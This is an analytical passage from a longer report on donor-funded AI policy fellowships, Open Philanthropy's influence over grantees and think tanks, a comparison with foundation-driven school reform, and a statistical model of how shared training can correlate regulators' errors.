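This is good news for fellowships in general, but 57% of the finalists also worked in government afterwards. Most people who become finalists are determined to serve, and many find another route into government. The method also can't fully account for finalists who dropped out because they had found a better job elsewhere, and their absence from government would make the fellowships look more effective than they were.

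If the 30-point effect applied to Horizon, nine of every ten fellows would end up in policy or government, and six of those nine would have got there anyway. The first class cost about $191,000 per fellow, so ten fellows would cost $1.91 million, or about $640,000 for each of the three additional people. That money also pays for at least half a year's work from each fellow, and usually a year or more, which may well justify the cost on its own.

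Horizon's real effect could be larger or smaller than the study's estimate. It could be larger because engineers with no policy experience start further from a policy job than the average finalist in the study. But some public fellowships let an agency hire the fellow directly at the end, which makes it easier to stay, so Horizon's effect could also be smaller. Horizon also steers some rejected applicants towards other programmes, so comparing its fellows with them would understate its total effect.

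Horizon already has enough fellows to test whether its fellowship has a large effect on who goes into policy. If 90% of fellows and 60% of narrowly rejected applicants went into policy, a study with about 32 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If 80% of the rejected applicants did, the study would need about 200 people in each group, which is more fellows than Horizon has placed. AAAS could run a similar study, since Knowledgespeak reported that it had over 130 applications for the six places in its 2023 cohort of AI fellows in Congress. No such study seems to exist for Horizon, TechCongress or the AAAS fellows.

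Researchers could measure the effect on offices separately, because Horizon's matching process creates a comparison group. Most fellows receive more than one offer, so each year some offices make an offer but don't get a fellow. Researchers could compare these offices with offices that did, for example by counting how often each group's bills draw on research, or by asking experts to grade the bills' technical sections without knowing which office wrote them.

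Congress has allowed this kind of experiment before. *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact* describes a programme that connects congressional offices with researchers who can answer their questions. Its pilot matched researchers with ten offices, which made 79 requests for evidence on children and young people. A randomised trial in Congress followed, and the programme's evaluators report that it affected how legislators used research in legislation. Scott, Collier and colleagues (2023), in *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement*, tested a related approach with state legislators in a randomised trial. The congressional programme did not pay anyone's salary in the offices it helped, so a study of AI fellows should compare offices that have a fellow with offices that can call a good researcher, as well as with offices that have no help.

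### Who else would have filled the desk?

Technology companies were willing to pay for AI fellows in Senate offices. At a dinner in July 2023, Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who still advised the company's chief executive and also advised OpenAI, suggested a cohort of AI fellows to the head of AAAS. By October, AAAS had placed six. Wagstaff (2026), a machine-learning researcher who advised Senator Mark Kelly, recalls that AAAS interviewed her on 15 August and offered her the job three days later. She flew to Washington on 30 August.

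Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia supplied about 35% of the money. AAAS said the companies had no say over who became a fellow or where the fellows went. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight still called the arrangement a conflict of interest and compared it to banks paying staff on the Banking Committee. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation linked companies to fellows more directly, with one fellow "presented by" Google and another by Facebook.

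The AAAS cohort shows that other funders would pay for AI expertise in Congress, and quickly. But the companies with the most at stake supplied over a third of the money, as one would expect from Zwetsloot's argument about independence.

Eric Schmidt's organisation, Schmidt Futures, also paid for technology staff at the White House and federal agencies, as did the Federation of American Scientists, a nonprofit. TechCongress had placed nearly 100 fellows by late 2023. It started with money from LinkedIn's co-founder, Reid Hoffman, but has since given up corporate donations in favour of foundations such as Knight and Ford. It is the most independent of the private alternatives. It also avoids applicants who only want to work on one technology, so it is less likely than Horizon to attract people with a fixed agenda on AI.

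These alternatives were partly tied to Horizon. Horizon gave AAAS $150,000 for the AI cohort, and Impala, a website that compiles charities' tax filings, also lists Horizon grants of $544,000 to the Federation of American Scientists and $240,000 to TechCongress. One of the AAAS fellows came from GovAI, which Good Ventures helps to fund. Without Horizon, some of the programmes that might have replaced it would have been smaller.

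| Alternative | Where the people worked | Who paid | Main limit as a substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAAS AI cohort, 2023–24 | Six Senate offices | AI companies (about 35%), foundations, nonprofits, individuals | Small, with money from companies the rules would affect |
| Schmidt Futures, Federation of American Scientists | White House and agencies | Schmidt's philanthropy; the Federation's donors, including Horizon | Private donors again |
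| TechCongress | Congress | Foundations | Under a third can stay |
| Federal Tech Force, from 2025 | Agencies | The government | Does not cover Congress |
| Company lobbyists | Any office that will meet them | The companies | They argue for their employer |

An office without a specialist can still ask lobbyists. *Capitol Hill Climbing*, by cainhillier, cites a finding by the campaign group Issue One that Meta had one lobbyist for every eight members of Congress in 2024, or about 67 in total. The AI companies spend less on lobbying than the largest technology firms, but Axios' *AI+ Government* reports that their spending has risen steadily.

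Placing fellows has not stopped companies from educating Congress. *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, June 2026) reported that an industry nonprofit had flown a dozen congressional aides to Austin to meet executives and lobbyists from Google, Nvidia, Dell and other companies. The companies wanted Congress to override state AI laws, and some of the aides were drafting the federal bill. A fellow in the office may still help a senator judge what the companies say.

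Without this money, the most likely outcome would have varied by office. Senators Martin Heinrich and Mike Rounds, two of the Senate leadership's main figures on AI, already had fellows funded by Open Philanthropy when they also received AAAS fellows. Without the Open Philanthropy fellows, both senators would almost certainly still have had an AI specialist, though one partly paid by AI companies. For offices like theirs, the donors changed who paid and added a second expert.

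A less prominent member would have been much less likely to get a replacement. AAAS had only six AI fellows, and TechCongress, with fewer than 100 placements in eight years, could reach only a small part of Congress at a time. The member's office would probably have had a general policy aide who covered AI along with several other subjects and relied on lobbyists and outside researchers for answers. In such offices, the donors' money probably did create expertise that would not otherwise have existed, at least for a year or two.

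How much capacity the grants added at each think tank depends on its other funding. CSET got almost all its money from Open Philanthropy, so most of its jobs would not have existed without those grants. RAND has large government contracts, so without the grants its researchers would probably have worked on something else.

Congress could also have paid for its own experts. Moore blames much of the shortage on Congress's 1995 decision to close the Office of Technology Assessment, its in-house adviser on technology. An aide to Senator Ron Wyden told Bordelon that bigger budgets for permanent staff would reduce the need for fellowships. Free fellows may make Congress less likely to fund those staff, though nobody appears to have tested this. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a centre-right think tank, points out that fellows usually leave within a year or two, so they don't give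 Congress lasting expertise.

Britain's Economic and Social Research Council launched a publicly funded pilot of similar placements in 2021, putting academics in policy roles. The early evaluation, ESRC (2024), covered 24 fellows. The pilot was about the size of a Horizon class, so a government can run such a scheme, though these fellows were academics rather than AI engineers.

### After the federal cuts

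The Trump administration's cuts in 2025 made technical staff scarcer and dismantled the Presidential Management Fellows programme, a public route into government and one of the four programmes in the study by Linos and colleagues. Linos told the Harvard Kennedy School that the immediate effect would be fewer highly skilled people in government, including specialists in data science and cybersecurity.

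The administration has since begun recruiting again. *After Workforce Cuts, Trump Administration Launches New Push* (Michelle, 2026) reports that OPM told agencies to hire more technology workers and people early in their careers. OPM wants early-career workers to make up at least 33% of outside hires (Newhouse, 2026, *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center*). OPM's director, Scott Kupor, now makes the same complaint as the defenders, telling graduates of a federal technology fellowship that "this government has starved for talent" (Robles, 2026, *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet*).

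The largest new scheme is Tech Force, which OPM launched in December 2025 to bring early-career technologists into agencies for two years. FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026) reports that about 500 were at work by mid-November, half the goal for the first cohort. Only ten had started by May, although OPM had hired about 200. The Energy Department's chief information officer blamed slow onboarding, and another official said the legal preference for veterans had made hiring difficult. These delays support the defenders' claim that government is bad at hiring technical people. But Tech Force put about 500 engineers to work in a year when Horizon was placing 35 fellows.

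If an agency needs someone to build or test software, the most likely alternative to a donor-funded fellow is now a Tech Force engineer. Tech Force is less useful to an agency that needs an experienced adviser on AI policy, because it recruits mostly junior people. That agency may also have lost its own specialist in the cuts, so without a fellow the job is more likely to go unfilled than it was in 2022. Tech Force does not supply staff to Congress, where the choice is still between private fellows, general staff and lobbyists.

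Tech Force has the same weakness as the private fellowships, since its engineers' terms end after two years. *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs* (Newhouse, 2026) describes a House bill that would give federal technology fellows a faster route to permanent jobs. If the bill passes, Tech Force could keep its engineers in government, while TechCongress and Horizon would still depend on host offices to hire their fellows.

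## Does the funder shape what grantees and fellows say?

A donor-funded fellow gives a senator advice that does not come from an AI company but might come from the donor. No critic has produced an instruction from Open Philanthropy telling a grantee what to conclude, though a funder can shape a debate without giving instructions.

A funder can shift the balance of published views by funding people who already agree with it. Suppose 100 AI analysts each write one paper, 30 of them favour licensing, and a donor pays those 30 enough to double their output. Pro-licensing papers rise from 30% of the total to 46% (60 of 130) without anyone changing their mind. If funders had selected people this way, the grantees would have held their views before their first grant.

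A funder can also choose which questions grantees study. A think tank with a grant to study AI-designed pathogens will publish on AI-designed pathogens, whatever it concludes about them. Its subjects would change after the grant, but its opinions on its old subjects would not.

Depending on a donor for work can make people keep quiet about things they believe. An analyst who expects to need the same donor for her next job may cut a paragraph that criticises the donor. This is hard to detect because the paragraph is never published, but some people might become more critical once they had another source of income.

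Finally, shared training and friendships can lead people to agree, even if the donor has no opinion on the subject. A fellow's views would then depend more on where she trained and whom she knows than on who funds her now.

### Who gets chosen

Horizon and Open Philanthropy both deny screening fellows for their beliefs about long-term AI risk. Read literally, the denial is compatible with Open Philanthropy's August 2022 document, which mentioned both an interest in catastrophic risks and ideological diversity. A committee can count an interest in catastrophic risk in a candidate's favour without requiring it.

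Such a preference would have only a modest effect on its own. If 20 of 100 good applicants shared the interest, and the committee was twice as likely to pick each of them as each of the others, they would take about five of fifteen places instead of three. Who applies probably matters more. The effective altruism movement advertises the fellowship to its members, and an engineer who has never worried about AI is less likely to leave her job for a year of AI policy, whoever runs the programme.

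Some fellows disagree with the movement. Zwetsloot said in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that fellows hold a diverse set of views on AI's existential dangers, and the Washington Examiner found that some had published essays criticising apocalyptic arguments about AI. The essays are better evidence than Zwetsloot's assurance because anyone can read them. But neither source shows what share of fellows are sceptical, and they could be a small minority. An anonymous survey of applicants and fellows would show whether the people Horizon admits are more worried than the people it turns down.

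Defenders can also point to the nine Republican and six Democratic congressional offices that had hosted fellows by late 2025, and to a placement at the conservative Heritage Foundation. This is decent evidence that Horizon does not favour a party. If each congressional placement were equally likely to go to either party, a split at least as uneven as nine to six would occur about 61% of the time. The placements are much weaker evidence that Horizon is neutral on catastrophic risk, which does not divide the parties neatly. For example, the licensing plan that worried Horizon's critics came from one Democrat and one Republican.

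In its call for AI governance proposals, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) tells applicants that familiarity with the perspective behind its AI grants will probably improve their odds. It also expects many strong applicants to hold views that differ significantly from those of most of its staff. Both statements can be sincere, but people who know an argument well are more likely than average to have been persuaded by it, so selecting for familiarity also selects for some agreement.

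### What Good Ventures will not pay for

Open Philanthropy's staff recommended grants, but Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, decided whether to fund them. In 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding a handful of areas that made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one programme. It said that it had made this decision itself, rather than Open Philanthropy's staff, because its leaders had taken on too much and wanted to concentrate on work they felt more committed to.

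The areas included the welfare of farmed invertebrates and wild animals, and research on whether AI systems could deserve moral consideration. Moskovitz explained part of his reasoning in an online discussion of the announcement. He thought research on digital minds encouraged the public to see AI safety as a worry about conscious machines, when AI could cause a catastrophe in many other ways. He also said that every grant took energy and reputation as well as money, and that he did not want to discover he had paid to give a platform to somebody he loathed.

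These events show that one donor's judgment about appearances could close a line of research, though none of them concerned AI legislation. Berger called the reliance on a single funder a structural risk and invited other donors to step in, and some did. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that lost Good Ventures' support for its work on invertebrates, found another foundation to pay for its insect research through 2026.

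The restriction that matters most in Washington concerns the political right. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the online forum LessWrong, had claimed that Open Philanthropy would not fund policy work that was even slightly right of centre. Lightcone had lost most of its Open Philanthropy funding, so he had both inside knowledge and a grievance. In late 2024, after Republicans won the White House and Congress, he publicly debated the claim with Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's AI governance grants.

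Muehlhauser began with a general defence, writing that his grantees very often disagreed with one another and sometimes campaigned for nearly opposite policies. He said Open Philanthropy had funded hundreds of people who rejected a basic premise of its work on catastrophic risk, including some who doubted that AI posed such a risk at all. His team, he wrote, spent almost no time advocating particular policies and put most of its money into developing talent and producing basic knowledge. He added that several grantees regularly criticised the leading AI companies, and some proposed rules that nearly all of those companies opposed.

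Muehlhauser also wrote that most people in AI governance, whether or not Open Philanthropy funded them, were personally left of centre. He therefore considered work with conservative audiences urgent and neglected, and regularly recommended it to several funders. When another participant noticed that he had not named Good Ventures among them, Muehlhauser confirmed that Good Ventures had said it was not the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. He called the boundaries of this exclusion fuzzy, but said it was far narrower than Habryka had claimed and that Good Ventures still funded plenty of work that engaged Republicans, such as Horizon's fellowships.

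The two men mainly disagreed about whether the restriction had any effect. Muehlhauser said that other donors had millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, available for right-of-centre work on AI risk, but that after years of searching his team had found only a few projects good enough to recommend. Habryka replied that those donors turned down most of Open Philanthropy's recommendations, as Muehlhauser had acknowledged, so a refusal from Good Ventures often meant no grant. He thought this discouraged people from starting such projects at all.

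If Habryka is right, the restriction is partly responsible for the shortage of projects, because founders who expect a refusal don't apply. By October 2025 Good Ventures was willing to consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work, case by case, and was again open to research on digital minds. If founders had been holding back, applications from the right should have risen after that. Coefficient Giving could publish the application numbers to show whether they did.

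### The argument over 95%

Habryka also estimated that Good Ventures supplied 95% or more of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced. Muehlhauser said this was untrue, including for his own team. He said Open Philanthropy advised more than twenty other philanthropists on catastrophic risks and had moved tens of millions of dollars of their money in the past year.

Habryka then offered to bet that the figure for 2024 would be above 90%, not counting grants the other donors would have made without Open Philanthropy's advice. He accepted that it could be substantially lower in AI governance, where he knew less.

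Berger's figures for all causes imply that about 15% of the money in 2024 came from outside donors and about 85% from Good Ventures, so Muehlhauser was right on the unadjusted numbers. Habryka had credited Open Philanthropy with about half of one large joint project. If half of all the outside money is credited to Good Ventures in the same way, its share rises to 92%, and Habryka would have won his bet. The share would reach 95% only if about 70% of the outside money would have gone to the same recipients anyway.

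The difference between 85% and 95% hardly matters to a grantee, because an organisation that Good Ventures turns down has to look to a much smaller pool of money in either case.

### Choosing the questions

Open Philanthropy has been explicit about choosing questions. Its *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* lists research and advocacy aimed at intermediate goals that staff had come to think would improve the outcome of very powerful AI. One goal was to make people more aware of how hard it is to be highly confident that an advanced system will behave as intended. Staff named two 2020 papers they had funded for this purpose, one by Lohn and one by Flournoy and colleagues.

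This list is stronger evidence of influence than anything in the screening dispute. Funding someone to raise awareness of a difficulty presupposes that the difficulty exists. Most specialists would agree that it does, so the assumption is reasonable, but a researcher who thought the problem exaggerated would be an odd choice for the grant. The list is also in tension with Muehlhauser's statement that his team did almost no direct advocacy, though both can be true because the team paid other people to advocate.

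The think tanks have rules to protect their independence. RAND told Politico that it has "strict guidelines that prevent any funder from influencing our analysis or outcomes". CSET said it has complete discretion over its research projects and recommendations. CNAS said it takes no institutional positions on policy and accepts money only for purposes that fit its mission.

CSET's rule is the broadest because it covers the choice of subject as well as the conclusion. But all three rules restrict what a donor can do after it has decided whom to fund. Under CNAS's rules, Paul Scharre was free to oppose licensing despite his 2020 grant from Open Philanthropy. A colleague with other views was also free to publish them, but did not have the grant.

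### Do grantees disagree in public?

Muehlhauser supported his claim about independent grantees with a colleague's list of times Open Philanthropy's staff and grantees had criticised AI companies. The list mistakenly included two journalists at Future Perfect, a section of the news site Vox that Open Philanthropy had never funded. The mistake shows how loosely the funder's own staff tracked who counted as a grantee, though it does not refute the claim.

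*The perils of AI safety's insularity*, published by Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, argues that a small group of funders, researchers and friends dominates AI safety and may mistake groupthink for truth. The article names Coefficient Giving and discloses the connection. It also quotes Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, who called a popular line of research into the inner workings of AI models "misguided" and partly blamed grantmakers for its popularity. Open Philanthropy had given his organisation $5.2 million in late 2022.

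So grantees can criticise the funder's circle and its priorities. This is weaker evidence that they disagree about legislation, which matters more to a senator. The best test would be a set of disputes in which each organisation had to take a side. Four good candidates are:

- SB 1047, a California safety bill for the largest models, which the governor vetoed in 2024;
- limits on exports of AI chips to China;
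- whether developers may publish the weights of powerful models, which lets anyone run and modify them;
- whether federal law should override state AI laws.

Nobody seems to have published a list of grantees' positions on all four, and the evidence on each is patchy. Horizon's fellows split over export controls even though their salaries came from the same donors, but the Examiner's account of the sceptics comes from an anonymous source.

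The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026) found ties to Open Philanthropy on one side of the dispute over state laws. The Secure AI Project, one of the groups promoting state rules, has a leader who spent seven years at Open Philanthropy and a policy director who also worked there. These staff ties don't show what current grantees think of a federal override. A grantee that publicly supported the override would be useful evidence for Muehlhauser.

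### The cost of speaking out

Open disagreement shows that career dependence has limits, but it doesn't show what people left unsaid. Habryka's best guess was that criticising Open Philanthropy was fairly safe and criticising Good Ventures or Moskovitz much less so. In the earlier discussion, he had told Moskovitz that the 2024 exits had made people more cautious about what they said and did. Moskovitz, relying on Habryka's account of what people felt, accepted that there was "empirically a chilling effect" from his decisions. He said he had not intended it and would try to reduce it.

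This evidence is unusual because the donor himself accepted it. But most of the people involved were in the effective altruism and rationalist communities, where many depended on a few donors for their work. A Horizon fellow has less to fear because she can look for a permanent job in Congress or an agency, where Moskovitz has no say over her salary.

Another critic accused Open Philanthropy of discouraging people from explaining the dangers of AI bluntly to policymakers. The critic suspected that the 2023 statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to that from pandemics and nuclear war could not have come from people deep in the funder's circle. This seems wrong. The Center for AI Safety organised the statement a few months after receiving the $5.2 million grant. A member of Open Philanthropy's AI governance staff, answering a similar accusation in a personal capacity, wrote that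 colleagues had been excited about the statement and had spent time finding more signatories.

The same staff member described the softer kind of influence. People, including some without grants, often asked Open Philanthropy what it thought of a plan, and staff told them if they considered it counterproductive. A grantee can ignore this advice, but she would need to be quite sure of herself, because the same organisation will assess her next application.

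Habryka said that METR and the Alignment Research Center, which does theoretical safety research, tried to avoid Open Philanthropy's grants because of conflicts of interest, although the Center had accepted one in the past. He added that the two organisations took up a large part of the money available from other donors, which left the remaining groups more dependent on Open Philanthropy.

Staff can also move from grantees to the funder. In July 2026, Coefficient Giving announced in *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026) that Watney would take over its grants for US AI policy. He had co-founded the Institute for Progress, a think tank that Coefficient Giving had supported from early on. The institute aims to speed up scientific and technological progress, so his appointment may widen the range of views among the people who choose grantees. The appointment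 also gives ambitious grantees another reason to stay on good terms with the funder, since it may be their next employer.

### Courses, forums and friends

The main study of the field's culture, *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), examines four places where people interested in AI safety form shared views: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. It argues that several overlapping communities have merged into one, with common values and ways of deciding what is true. Because the community's members work in companies, universities and policy organisations, its ideas keep reaching public debates about AI.

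The study describes these practices in detail, but it did not set out to measure how far people's opinions converge, and it mostly leaves out parallel communities such as AI ethics researchers. Its evidence would look much the same whether forums changed people's minds or attracted people who already agreed. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) uses the study to warn of an "epistemic monoculture", a field in which everyone relies on the same methods and assumptions. It proposes that researchers publish their methods and the results of attempts to break their own systems, so that outsiders can challenge them. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) describes a related division, in which safety and ethics researchers share terms such as "alignment" but differ in their motives and scope.

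The FTX Future Fund gave the community a lot of money in 2022 and then collapsed, and Ahmed and colleagues observe that the community was "still going strong" afterwards. This suggests that members did not hold their views only because FTX paid them, since otherwise many should have changed their minds or left. But Open Philanthropy was still paying for much of the field, so this was only a partial test.

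Social ties in the field are unusually close. Transformer reports that METR has hired people from Coefficient Giving and from Longview Philanthropy, another funder with ties to effective altruism. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center. That center's founder, Paul Christiano, later became head of safety at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. Some researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area live with, date and socialise only with one another.

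Horizon has similar ties. The Examiner reported that its senior director for programmes, like Zwetsloot, came from CSET, and that Matheny once sat on Horizon's advisory board. The same few people have therefore trained fellows, run the think tanks that host them and advised the programme.

One researcher told Transformer that hiring someone you already know is much easier than checking the background of a stranger from the internet. People in a small field may recruit their friends for this ordinary reason, without any donor intending it. New donors would therefore not necessarily bring in new people if they asked the same researchers whom to hire.

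### What happened in school reform

American education has the best-studied example of foundations trying to change federal policy through grantees. In the 2000s the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation and the Broad Foundation wanted states to judge teachers partly by their pupils' test results. *Reforming the Education Debate*, in Stanford Social Innovation Review, describes how the political scientists Sarah Reckhow and Megan Tompkins-Stange studied the campaign. They combined the foundations' tax documents, interviews with foundation officials and congressional testimony about teacher quality, and tracked which witnesses cited the same reports to see how closely the groups were connected.

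According to a summary by Anthony Cody, a former science teacher and a critic of the Gates Foundation, the two foundations together cut their grants to local nonprofits by 59% after inflation and raised grants for national advocacy by 140%, to nearly $60 million in 2010. He also wrote that the share of witnesses testifying on teacher quality who came from groups with Gates money rose from about 15% in 2003 to nearly 60% by 2011.

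Part of this large jump may be due to Gates funding groups that Congress already liked to invite. *How the Political Economy of Knowledge Production Shapes Education Policy* (Reckhow, Tompkins-Stange and Galey-Horn, 2021) went further and compared what witnesses said, using testimony from 2003 to 2015 and 60 interviews with people close to the policy. Witnesses from groups with foundation grants were more likely to support the new teacher evaluations. Witnesses who mentioned specific research were not.

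This association between funding and opinion could as easily come from funders choosing sympathetic groups as from funders changing groups' minds. The interviews suggest more direct influence in some cases. An informant on the Gates Foundation, describing how it commissioned studies, said that "you pretty much know what the report is going to say" before the work begins. No one has produced a comparable admission about Open Philanthropy's AI grants.

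Changes in law followed quickly. From 2009 the federal government encouraged states to link teacher evaluations to test scores, and more than two-thirds significantly changed how they judged teachers. In *More than Patrons*, Reckhow attributes the speed to the alignment between the foundations and the Department of Education. Senior Gates staff had moved into the department, which helped create that alignment. School districts objected later, and Jeffrey Henig of Columbia University's Teachers College warned that concentrating resources in this way narrowed the range of ideas in national debate.

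The history of education funding also weakens the defence that Horizon's hosts come from both parties. Gates and Broad funded the American Enterprise Institute on the right, the Center for American Progress on the left, and civil rights groups, yet one argument about teacher quality still became dominant. A funder that supports both sides can reduce partisan bias while increasing agreement on the one issue it cares about.

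The comparison has limits because Gates and Broad wanted a specific policy that officials could adopt at once, and had allies in the department that could adopt it. Tompkins-Stange, whose research Philanthropy Daily describes, calls this an "outcome-oriented" approach. She contrasts it with the "field-oriented" approach of the Ford and Kellogg foundations, which were more hands-off with the advocacy groups they supported and had less specific policies in mind.

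Open Philanthropy's AI grants have features of both models. Horizon's fellowships, in which the hosts set the work, are close to the field-oriented model, while the grants to promote particular intermediate goals are closer to Gates's. Coefficient Giving may now be moving towards the Gates model, since Watney is hiring "policy entrepreneurs" as well as grantmakers for his US AI policy team, though the announcement also promises pluralism and well-informed debate about the tradeoffs. The team's grants should make it clearer which model it follows, depending on whether they pay people to study a question or to win support for an answer.

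## Can a shared funder make many regulators think alike?

A minister deciding whether an AI model is too dangerous to allow into her country may look at what other governments concluded. If testers in London, Washington and Brussels all found the model safe, she can reasonably feel surer that it is. But the people who advised all three may have learned about AI from the same courses, papers and think tanks. A mistake in that shared material could then appear in all three verdicts, so their agreement would be weaker evidence of safety than three independent verdicts.

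If regulators tend to be wrong about the same things in the same direction, their errors are correlated, and the group provides fewer independent opinions than its size suggests.

### How many opinions are ten regulators worth?

Suppose n regulators each estimate the same quantity, such as how much a model would help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen. Each estimate is the truth plus an error that averages zero over many questions. Every regulator's errors have the same variance v, which measures how far off the estimates tend to be. Let r be the correlation between any two regulators' errors. It is 0 if knowing one regulator's error doesn't help predict another's, and 1 if their errors are always identical.

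If the minister averages the n estimates, the variance of the average is:

v × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The sum of the n errors has n variances, each equal to v, and n(n − 1) covariances, each equal to rv. Taking the average divides all of that by n². An average of m independent estimates would have variance v/m, so setting the two expressions equal gives the effective number of independent views:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

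Ten regulators with independent errors are worth ten independent views. If the correlation between their errors, r, is 0.1, they are worth 5.3, and if it is 0.3, they are worth 2.7. Adding more regulators soon helps very little, because the effective number of independent views, m, can never exceed 1/r. At r = 0.3, a thousand regulators would be worth about 3.3 views.

The formula comes from survey statistics. Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) credits it to Kish and applies it to nine AI models from seven developers. The models judged how 1,000 pairs of sentences were logically related, and Kohli scored their answers against the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, while nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer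 than one. When the models were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% for independent judges of similar quality.

The r for regulators could be much lower or higher than the 0.39 for language models. But the example shows that r can be measured when the right answers are known, and that unanimity can be much less reassuring than it looks.

### How a common source creates correlation

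A simple model connects r to the AI governance talent pipeline. Suppose part of each regulator's error comes from a source they all share, such as an assumption taught on a fellowship course, and the rest is the regulator's own. If the shared part has weight s, regulator i's error is:

error = s × C + (1 − s) × Oᵢ

C is the common error and Oᵢ is the regulator's own. If C and all the Oᵢ are independent and have equal variances, two regulators' errors have only the s × C part in common, so:

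r = s² / (s² + (1 − s)²)

| Weight of the common source, s | Correlation of errors, r | Effective views out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 9.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.06 | 6.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.16 | 4.2 |
| 0.4 | 0.31 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.8 |

The weight s reflects how much staff who came through the pipeline influence an agency's judgments, not their share of its staff or the share of their past salaries that a donor paid. An agency with twenty former fellows in junior posts could have an s near zero, while an agency with only one could have an s of 0.5 if she is in charge of testing.

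A small common influence improves the average. Among ten regulators, a common source with a weight s of 1/11, about 9%, counts as much in the average as each regulator's own judgment, so it acts as an eleventh independent opinion and lowers the variance of the average from 0.100 to 0.091. The average is worse than it would be without the common source only when s exceeds 2/11, about 18%. At s = 0.5 the variance is 0.275. A regulator's staff can therefore read the same good think tank as everyone else without harm, as long as they do most of their own thinking.

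Regulators would share some errors even without a shared funder, because they read the same research and rely on the same companies for information. *SynthAVE* (2026), another rough comparison from AI, measured the errors of 21 AI judges that checked product data. The errors had a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Sharing a family added about 0.2, but most of the correlation existed without it. A critic of the pipeline needs to estimate the equivalent of that extra 0.2, because using the total would attribute all of regulators' shared errors to donors.

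### Better regulators, worse average

Shared training presumably also makes regulators more accurate. Suppose untrained regulators have independent errors with a variance of 1, and training halves the variance but raises r to 0.3. The table shows the variance of the average in each case.

| Number of regulators | Untrained, r = 0 | Trained, r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
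| 5 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.185 |

Training improves each regulator's judgment, but the average judgment of ten trained regulators is almost twice as bad as that of ten untrained ones. With four or fewer regulators, training improves the average too. The three official bodies that currently matter most for advanced AI are the American, British and European ones, so on these numbers the pipeline would still be worth having.

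The result for ten also depends on the untrained regulators making independent mistakes, which is unlikely. If their errors already had a correlation of 0.2, the variance of their average would be 0.28, and training would reduce it to 0.185. Training breaks even at a starting correlation of about 0.09.

It also matters who uses the estimates. A citizen who lives under one regulator would rather have the trained one, whatever the other nine do. A minister who is reassured by agreement abroad has more reason to worry about r. She should still consult all ten regulators, but she shouldn't treat their agreement as ten separate confirmations. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (2014) defines a crowd as wise if a weighted average of its members' judgments has a smaller expected squared error than one member picked at random. The ten trained regulators pass that test, with an expected squared error of 0.185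 for their average against 0.5 for a single regulator.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

The formula for m has no term for a constant bias, because correlation measures whether errors rise and fall together from one question to the next. If a course made every regulator overestimate danger by the same amount on every question, their errors would be no more correlated than before. But a constant bias of 0.3, on the scale where an untrained regulator's variance is 1, adds 0.3² = 0.09 to the expected squared error of the average. That nearly doubles the error of ten independent regulators, and adding more regulators wouldn't reduce the 0.09.

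Agencies also do not average their opinions. An agency may copy a larger one, and the resulting correlation has nothing to do with who trained the staff. Ministers overrule their technical advisers, so a shared error among the staff may never reach a decision.

The most important omission is that regulators may agree because they are right. If three agencies each watch a model break into computer systems and conclude that it has this ability, the evidence is enough to explain their agreement, even if they share a funder. The correlation in the formula is between the agencies' errors, so knowing that they agree is not enough to calculate it.

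Independent experts can also make the same mistake on a hard question because the available evidence is misleading. Kohli tried to allow for this by comparing the panel with simulated independent judges who found the same items difficult. On the main dataset, difficulty explained only about 7% of the gap between the real panel and the simulated one. Nobody has done the same for regulators, and the questions they face, such as whether a model could escape its developers' control, are probably harder to score than sentences.

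### Where the officials came from

This section uses "regulator" loosely, since only the EU AI Office enforces binding rules. The backgrounds of some senior people at the three official bodies, and of related White House advisers, are documented.

The clearest overlap is Paul Christiano, a former Open Philanthropy adviser who worked for the British taskforce and later for the American body. If he was wrong about something, two governments could have made the same mistake. Other examples are David Krueger, who was on the same taskforce, and Jason Matheny and Benjamin Buchanan, who went from CSET to the Biden White House.

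That list is short and mostly covers the years up to 2024. It leaves out the ordinary technical staff, who write most of the assessments, and there is much less information about the EU AI Office than about the other two bodies. There are too few names to estimate s for any of the three.

The recent leaders of the American body mostly came from elsewhere. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, in April 2026, then changed its mind while he was still joining. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that the administration pushed him out after four days because of his ties to Anthropic. His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration. Fall resigned in July, and Arvind Raman,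 director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), became acting head, according to The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026).

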